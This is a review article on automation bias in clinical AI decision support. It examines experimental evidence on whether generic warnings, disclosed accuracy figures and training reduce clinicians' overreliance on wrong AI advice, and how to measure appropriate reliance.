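# Whether warnings, training and disclosed accuracy protect clinicians from wrong AI advice

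## Wrong AI advice and the three safeguards meant to counter it

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about a particular patient when they are making a decision. A familiar example is the alert that appears when two prescribed drugs interact dangerously. Newer systems learn from large collections of past cases, and clinicians use them to read scans, estimate the risk of a complication or suggest a diagnosis. In some tasks they clearly help. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which those reading the scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

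The same systems also make mistakes, and clinicians often follow the wrong advice. Hospitals and manufacturers rely on three safeguards: warning users that the AI can err, telling them how accurate it is, and training them, sometimes on cases where it failed. All three are meant to change how clinicians use the software, without changing the software itself.

### What the advice looks like

Much of the AI in radiology draws marks on images. In a mammogram, for example, the software gives regions a suspicion score and outlines only those that pass a cut-off. The absence of an outline also works as advice, since a reader can easily take an unmarked image to mean that there is nothing to find.

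Other systems produce a risk score for the whole patient. The Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert when it estimates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before any independent group had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had kept using it without recognising this. Clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time can't easily tell how often the model is wrong.

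The advice can also be a category. Radiologists sort breast images on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which guides what happens to the patient next, and software can propose a category for each image. Finally, a language model such as GPT-4 can write a diagnosis in prose, with reasons. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written patient cases (vignettes). The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

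Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters because it changes how much work it takes to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is relevant to the safeguards because each is supposed to make people check the advice.

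### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Clinicians can follow wrong advice without showing this bias. If a system is nearly always right and a scan is ambiguous, it is sensible for a radiologist to accept the system's reading, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), an older experiment with prescribing alerts, shows the main kinds of error in one study. 120 senior medical students were given nine patient scenarios and a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario included one drug dangerous for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the system had no alerts, had correct alerts, or failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one.

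| Alerts in the scenario | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The students missed about half of the dangerous drugs when they had no alert system, and more than three quarters when they had one that failed to flag them. A commission error means acting on the system's wrong advice, as students did when they withheld a safe drug after a false alarm.

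Commission errors occur in image reading too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine readers examined twenty brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated normal spots as certainly free of an aneurysm 23.3% of the time when the software had wrongly marked them, against 63.3% when they saw the same scans without the marks. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with the marks and 9 without. The three very experienced readers gave the "certainly free" rating equally often with and without the marks.

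Overreliance, the wider term, means accepting wrong AI advice in any form. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting correct AI advice. The 8.3% in the table is an example, since those students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug.

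### How far wrong advice pulls readers

Two mammography experiments indicate how large the problem is. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

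On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked around less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the drop in sensitivity.

More surprisingly, readers did better with AI than without it on the 14 cases that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the version published in *Radiology* in July 2026, shows one such case. Without AI, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in a normal mammogram. With AI, which put three marks on the image with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two did. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

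The study's design cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, because every reader did the unaided round first and both changes were towards recalling fewer women for further tests. Still, the result on missed cancers fits earlier work. *The message matters* summarises experiments in which people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers when a computer prompt marked the right place, but missed more than they did unaided when it failed to. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limits that the researchers acknowledged, including the use of a single vendor's software and readers who had little experience of working with AI.

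Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested suggested categories instead of marks. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would propose a BI-RADS category for each of 50 mammograms, but the researchers had picked the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

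Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with right and wrong AI suggestions but had no round without AI, so part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped them. Taib and colleagues did include an unaided round, so their 32-point drop is closer to a measure of harm. Both teams also used far more AI errors than a screening unit would normally see, 12 in 40 cases and 28 in 60. Their experiments show that skilled readers are susceptible to wrong advice, but are of little use for estimating how many patients this affects.

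Pooled evidence suggests a smaller average effect. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, and estimated that erroneous advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. The 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice often found that incorrect advice lowered performance.

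### Why the safeguards are supposed to work

Researchers who find automation bias tend to recommend information or teaching. Goddard and colleagues listed training among the measures that might reduce it. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the system's confidence level for each of its outputs and teaching them how it arrives at them, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America.

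The safeguards rest mostly on a theory of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, information and experience shape a person's beliefs about a system. Those beliefs shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if time and workload allow. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than its abilities warrant, and to leave it unused when they trust it less. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's abilities. Each safeguard acts near the start of the model, by changing people's information or experience.

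Users who get a generic warning learn only that the AI can make mistakes. The warning is meant to make them trust the system somewhat less, and so check the patient's own data more carefully before accepting its output. Because users don't learn how often the AI errs, or where, they lose trust in its advice generally. Lyell and colleagues gave all their students roughly this kind of warning, telling them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, so they should always double-check them in the drug reference. The error rates in the table occurred despite this warning, but without an unwarned group to compare, nobody can tell whether they would otherwise have been worse.

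The effect of disclosing an AI system's accuracy should depend on how accurate the user already believed it to be. A radiologist who assumed that the software was almost never wrong should trust it less after learning that it errs in one case out of ten, while a colleague who expected three errors in ten should trust it more. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which sharing performance figures raised clinicians' trust. Disclosure can therefore be expected to reduce overreliance only among people who overestimate the system, and it may increase overreliance among others.

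Training works through experience as well as information. Experiments use experience to create trust, which shows that researchers expect it to have a strong effect. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five correctly marked aneurysms, partly to build confidence in the tool. Failure-case training does the reverse, showing learners real or staged errors before they rely on the system. It could teach them to recognize specific errors as well as to be doubtful. In the aneurysm study, half of the false marks were ordinary loops in a blood vessel, and a reader who has seen the software make that mistake several times knows what to look for. An AI literacy course is broader, teaching how AI works, what it gets wrong and how to check its output.

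Information about an AI's errors may not change clinicians' behaviour, even if it lowers their trust. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark for legal reasons even when they doubted it, and lowering their trust further would hardly change that. Checking the advice can also fail. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it. The problem may not be limited to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If people defer to advice in general, a warning that AI can be wrong may address only part of the cause.

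The largest gap is between trusting a system less and using it better. A user's trust can exactly match a system's average accuracy and still be the same for correct and incorrect outputs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, and 20 of those used novices.

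Clinicians have some ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which participants agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. A safeguard might sharpen that ability (discrimination), or it might only make people less willing to accept anything the AI produces (a change in their acceptance threshold). In the second case, they would catch more errors but also reject more good advice, including marks on real cancers. Experiments on warnings, accuracy figures and training therefore need to test whether any drop in trust leads people to reject the wrong outputs in particular.

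## How to judge whether a safeguard works

A safeguard that makes clinicians warier of all advice can leave them less accurate overall, because a good system gives correct advice far more often than wrong advice. Anyone judging a safeguard therefore needs to see how clinicians did when the AI was right and, separately, when it was wrong.

### Combining the two results

Let p be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let c be the clinician's final accuracy in those cases, and w the clinician's final accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Then:

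overall accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × w

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum for yes/no decisions, adding the correct advice people follow to the wrong advice they override.

Suppose a safeguard lowers c by some number of points and raises w by some other number. Overall accuracy rises only if:

gain on w > p ÷ (1 − p) × loss on c

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a safeguard that lowers clinicians' accuracy by one percentage point on correct advice must raise it by nine points on wrong advice to keep overall accuracy the same (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9). The required gain is four points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and nineteen for one that is right 95% of the time, so extra caution becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

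In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were 26 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the suggested category was wrong, and less than 3 points more accurate when it was right. If the suggestions had been right 90% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the 26-point lead would have added 2.6 points to overall accuracy, about as much as the 2.3 points added by the much smaller lead on correct suggestions.

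Overall accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed cancer usually matters more than a needless recall. Evaluators can weight the two sides of the break-even condition by harm. If accepting wrong advice did nine times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, a point-for-point trade would break even at p = 0.9. But both mistakes can cause the same harm, since a radiologist can miss a cancer by rejecting a correct mark on a tumour or by accepting a false all-clear. For screening, sensitivity and specificity are therefore useful alongside c and w.

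### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A reader making yes/no decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time might accept 90% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the reader is right in 90% of cases where the AI is right (c) and 30% of cases where it is wrong (w). Overall accuracy is 84%.

Now the hospital adds a warning, and the reader accepts only 50% of the wrong advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the correct advice the reader still accepts. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a way to judge this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people trying to detect wrong AI outputs.

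The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the reader as more or less plausible. Correct advice tends to seem more plausible than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems more plausible than some correct advice. In the simplest version of the theory, plausibility follows one bell curve for correct advice and another of the same width for wrong advice. The reader accepts any advice that seems more plausible than a cut-off, called the acceptance threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

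If a reader accepts 90% of correct advice, the centre of the correct-advice curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the cut-off. If the same reader accepts 70% of wrong advice, the centre of the wrong-advice curve is 0.52 above it. The difference, about 0.76, is the reader's d′. A warning that only raises caution moves the cut-off up and leaves d′ the same. If the cut-off rises until the reader accepts half of the wrong advice, the reader accepts only about 77.5% of the correct advice, and overall accuracy falls to about 75%.

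| Reader | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90% | 70% | 84% | 60% |
| More cautious, same discrimination | 77.5% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

The last row shows a safeguard that reduces acceptance of wrong advice by the same 20 points but leaves acceptance of correct advice at 90%, so accuracy rises to 86%. The safeguards in the last two rows would look equally effective in a study that reported only how often people accepted wrong advice.

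None of these readers matches the 90% that the AI would achieve alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice must be less accurate than the AI, however well they choose what to reject. The cautious reader in the table follows about 75%, and so could not match the AI. A good system therefore leaves little room for extra caution, but this doesn't settle whether a hospital should keep a human reader, since there are also ethical and legal reasons to have one.

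Overall accuracy can hide the difference too. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow half of its advice at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One intervention leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90% of the advice, including all of the wrong advice. Both raise accuracy to 60%.

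Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to measure the two problems separately. They first calculate the score an ideal decision-maker could get by choosing, case by case, between a person's own answer and the AI's. They then recalculate it with the ideal decision-maker required to accept the AI's answer as often as the real participants did. Any drop between the first score and the second is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

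Guo and colleagues applied this approach to an earlier experiment in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but this explained very little of their loss relative to the ideal decision-maker. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination between answers they should have accepted and answers they should have rejected. The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard because, in the main analysis, it effectively knows which answer is right, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions. If clinicians resemble these participants, a warning that only changes how much advice they accept would help them little.

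Other ways of presenting AI advice have had mixed effects in experiments. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), which compared different roles for an AI assistant, casting it as a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations improved people's handling of advice by 2.1 to 3.8 points overall, but people did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without).

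### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Acceptance rates don't show whether the advice changed a clinician's answer. A radiologist who agrees with a correct AI reading may have followed it, or may have reached the same conclusion anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed.

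Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice. Someone who handled every disagreement perfectly would score 100% on both.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance have to be read together, because people can score well on the first by ignoring the AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. This means people switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time when it was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. They mostly ignored the AI and showed almost no sign of telling its good advice from its bad.

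When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance fell to 69%. Since the fall in self-reliance was not statistically significant, Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. They may be right, but their data are also compatible with a true fall of about ten points. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off, with example-based explanations raising relative AI reliance and lowering relative self-reliance.

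For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. When a first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, the dermatologists corrected it in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When a first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%, and switched to the wrong answer in the other 82. Overall, the advice raised their accuracy by about one percentage point.

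Küper and colleagues found by another test that the dermatologists relied only very slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice. The dermatologists lost far more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, so a warning about wrong advice would have addressed the smaller problem.

The two measures leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, where the advice may do harm by making the clinician more confident in the mistake. They also require a first answer without AI, which many clinical systems don't collect. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it, so the results may not carry over to a radiologist who sees the AI's marks from the start. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Where a system shows its advice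 immediately, c and w are the more natural measures.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more generally to scoring clinicians on whether they accept or reject the AI's advice, because clinicians may adopt only part of a recommendation and wrong advice may still prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up. This criticism is fair for studies that count agreement with the AI, but weaker for those that score the clinician's final decision about the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, for instance, letting radiologists write their diagnosis in free text as they normally would.

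### Design faults to look for

Many studies have design faults that prevent them from showing that a safeguard works, whatever their results. Six of these faults are worth checking for.

The most useful comparison is between people who use the same AI on the same cases, with the safeguard randomly assigned. Some experiments can't make this comparison because everyone gets the safeguard. Lyell and colleagues, for example, warned all of their students. A group working without AI doesn't solve this, because comparing it with the others shows the combined effect of the AI and the warning. Testing the same people before and after they get the safeguard is weaker than random assignment, since they may change for other reasons, such as practice or fatigue.

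Some researchers measure trust as a proxy for decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own trust and reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. Among the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured attitudes such as trust and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Only two reported how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

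AI errors are often far more frequent in experiments than in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose the cases so that participants saw it fail half the time. Researchers do this because a realistic error rate would give them very few wrong outputs to study, and hospitals that seed errors in their own tests face the same choice. But the higher error rate makes caution look more useful than it would be in practice. In the last column of the table, the purely cautious reader, who loses nine points with a good AI, gains four when half of the advice is wrong. With these acceptance rates, the warning helps only if the AI is right less than about 62% of the time.

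If such a study reports c and w separately, readers can correct the arithmetic by putting the real system's accuracy into the formula, but they cannot correct for changes in behaviour. People who see the AI fail every few minutes may become more suspicious of it than they would on a ward where it fails once a week.

A study may test a safeguard on students or members of the public instead of clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies that compared how often experts and non-experts followed AI advice. Experts followed it less often in five, and the other five showed no clear difference. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A warning that helps students who accept nearly all AI advice could therefore harm specialists who, like the dermatologists, already reject most of the advice they disagree with.

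A single-session study cannot show whether a safeguard's effect lasts. Clinicians may read a warning carefully on the first day and ignore it by the end of the month, or they may learn the system's weaknesses as they use it. Only one of the 45 studies in the review tracked how clinicians' decisions with AI changed over time, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

A finding of "no significant difference" from a small study is weak evidence that a safeguard fails, because the study may have had too few people or too few wrong outputs to detect an effect. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, helps readers judge whether the safeguard did nothing or the study was too small. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the interval implies that people given explanations overrode between about 32% and 44% of wrong advice, compared with 40% without explanations.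 A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. If the interval had extended to 60%, the same finding would have been very weak evidence that explanations don't help.

Small samples can also produce gains by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, and rejects the other three has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

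## Warnings that say the AI can make mistakes

A generic warning is the cheapest safeguard, since a manufacturer can add one line to a screen or a hospital can put the message in an introductory video. It helps only if it prompts users to check the advice and they find the error. Researchers have tested such warnings on medical students, radiologists and members of the public, with mostly disappointing results. The clearest benefit came from an experiment with members of the public, but most of it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

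### The ChatGPT notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard notice in a randomised trial. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three vignettes, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, they read feedback, presented under ChatGPT's name, which argued that the other diagnosis was correct. Only one of the two groups saw a prominent notice with the feedback, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their diagnosis.

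They did so in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to about 8% to 32% of diagnoses changed, so the notice could have halved the rate or doubled it. The paper's title calls the warnings a failure, which is a stronger conclusion than the interval supports.

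The trial also can't show whether the notice helps people catch errors. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately wrote each vignette to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong, and the feedback always opposed the student's choice. Whether a student switched or kept their answer therefore doesn't show whether they recognized wrong advice. The trial measured how readily students take advice (their acceptance threshold), but not their discrimination.

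Kıyak and colleagues also report the "weight of advice", a common measure in research on how people use advisers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 100, hears an adviser suggest 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The students gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis, and the researchers conclude that this was too little. It may be wrong to read much into the gap, because the measure suits numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way toward the advice.

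With only two diagnoses, a student either switches (a weight of 1) or stays (a weight of 0), so the average weight is the share of diagnoses that changed. A student who keeps the same diagnosis but whose confidence falls from 90% to 60% counts as having ignored the advice.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the notice made no difference because the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly lower their reliance on it, a floor effect. This is plausible, since the students rejected the advice about 85% of the time. Even a warning that prevented a third of the changes of answer would have lowered the rate of change by only five percentage points. But the rate may have been low for other reasons. The students had already committed to an answer, and each vignette contained good evidence for it. Many had probably also seen the notice before when using ChatGPT, including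 those in the group without it.

Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). This was the one sign of an effect. The notice may have made some of these students think harder, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Videos for radiologists

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test in qualified clinicians. The researchers asked 92 radiologists, about two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, to read 15 mammograms online. Radiologists could click a button to see a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves but presented them as an AI system's. They made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong,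 six by one category and two by two categories.

Three of the seven groups tested different amounts of explanation, and the other four tested attitudes to AI. Before starting, one of these four watched a video about AI's strengths in diagnosis, another watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third watched one about both, and the fourth watched nothing. Specialists in medical AI presented the videos, so the one on pitfalls was a more forceful warning than a line of text.

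Across the whole study, radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The videos made no significant difference to their errors.

The groups were small, however. If they were about equal in size, each had around 13 radiologists, who together saw about 100 wrong suggestions. A comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its results do make it unlikely that a video on AI's pitfalls removes most of the problem.

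Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a radiologist's general attitude towards AI has little effect once they have an image, a heatmap and a specific suggestion in front of them. They also point out that 71% of participants had no experience with AI, although participants were used to reading mammograms. Radiologists who have seen a system fail in their own work might respond differently to the same video.

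Even if the video had made the radiologists more sceptical, it might not have helped. When they disagreed with the AI's suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, partly because most of the suggestions were right. If a warning had made them disagree more often without helping them choose when, most of the extra disagreements would probably have been mistakes.

There is little other evidence on qualified clinicians. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it, but it does show that physicians trained in AI can still be vulnerable to its mistakes.

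### An easy task with members of the public

The best evidence in favour of generic warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Two of its three experiments tested a generic warning, and the other tested a stated error rate. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether each picture had more dark cells or more light ones.

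An AI system gave a recommendation for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, always those with 60% dark cells and 40% light cells. None of these ten appeared among the first ten pictures, so that participants would not start with a bad impression of the AI. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI.

In Experiment 2, all 198 participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read a warning that AI systems can be biased or make wrong recommendations. They saw this warning once, on a separate screen before the task. Experiment 3 used the same warning with 243 new participants and added a group who read it but worked without AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the pictures on which the AI was wrong.

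| Experiment and type of AI error | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, false positives | 15% | 35% | no such group |
| Experiment 2, false negatives | 19% | 24% | no such group |
| Experiment 3, both types | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In Experiment 2, warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall. The warning seems to have worked better against false positives, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to combine the two rows. On average, warned participants misclassified about 17% of these pictures, and unwarned participants about 30%.

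The warning also did almost no harm when the AI was right, as both groups still gave the correct answer on more than 98% of those pictures. In the break-even formula, w rose by about 12 points and c stayed the same. But anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see the right answer, so checking was unlikely to make them reject good advice. A radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may still not see the right answer, so checking could lead them to reject good advice.

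Experiment 3 was much less encouraging. While the AI was on, warned participants misclassified 32% of the pictures it got wrong and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People working without AI misclassified only 4% of the same pictures, so the AI caused most of the errors, and the warning prevented few of them.

Vicente and Matute think the warning helped more after they switched the AI off. On the same type of picture, the unwarned group still made errors 24% of the time, the warned group 15% and the group that had never had AI 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, so the researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake on their own. This evidence is weak because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not itself significant. The gap was wider in Experiment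 2, where the error rate was about 14% with the warning and 28% without it.

Most participants didn't need the warning to learn that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 2, 82% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, and on average these people estimated that 20.5% of the recommendations were wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. The results in Experiment 3 were similar. Yet many people still followed the AI's wrong recommendations on pictures where the right answer was clearly visible.

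### More checking without better decisions

A warning might fail because people ignore it, or because they check more and still miss the error. A hiring experiment helps separate these explanations because it recorded what people looked at. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Some participants read beforehand that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

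These participants did check somewhat more. For the first job they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information on applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. Most other measures of checking showed no significant difference.

Participants who saw the warning did not choose significantly better applicants than the control group. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. One reason may be that the task was too easy, since every group averaged more than four out of five. A generic warning also doesn't tell people where to check. For the second job, the warned participants did their extra checking in the chatbot conversations,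 but the planted errors were visible only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds.

The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 versus 3.72. If clinicians responded the same way, a warning could leave them more confident in decisions that were no more accurate. A hospital that evaluated the warning with a satisfaction survey would then think it had worked.

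Other research also finds that warnings change attitudes more easily than decisions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with wrong answers from chatbots and similar systems. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one of the studies, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-written false claims.

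Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated quantities from images with help from a language model. The researchers tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen and two other ways of presenting the advice. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the right advice. This is what we would expect if a disclaimer makes people less willing to accept advice in general, without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

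The evidence on patients is weaker still. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. It is hard to say what caused the differences, because the disclaimers were worded differently and the researchers did not vary them independently of the advice.

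### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2, the warning reduced errors while the AI was on by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 22. In Experiment 3 the reduction was 3 points, with a 95% interval from a 15-point reduction to a 9-point increase. These are rough estimates calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The intervals overlap a great deal, and together the experiments are compatible with a real reduction of around 9 points, which Experiment 2 overstated and Experiment 3 understated by chance.

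The difficulty of the task probably matters too. A warning can prompt a second look, but that helps only if the person can then spot the error. In the tissue task they nearly always could, since people without AI were right 96% of the time on the pictures that mattered. In the mammography study, radiologists chose the right category only 61% of the time when they didn't open the AI's suggestion, so looking harder would often not have been enough. The medical students had no clear error to find. Experiment 3 shows that a warning can fail even when the task is easy.

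Initial trust is a less complete explanation. It may explain the result in medical students, who rejected most of the advice with or without the notice, but it can't explain the result in radiologists, who were wrong 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and so had plenty of room to become more careful. Perhaps a warning's effect depends on whether people learn anything new from it. Someone who thinks the AI is infallible might learn a lot from a generic warning, but few people may still think that, especially among clinicians who have used a chatbot.

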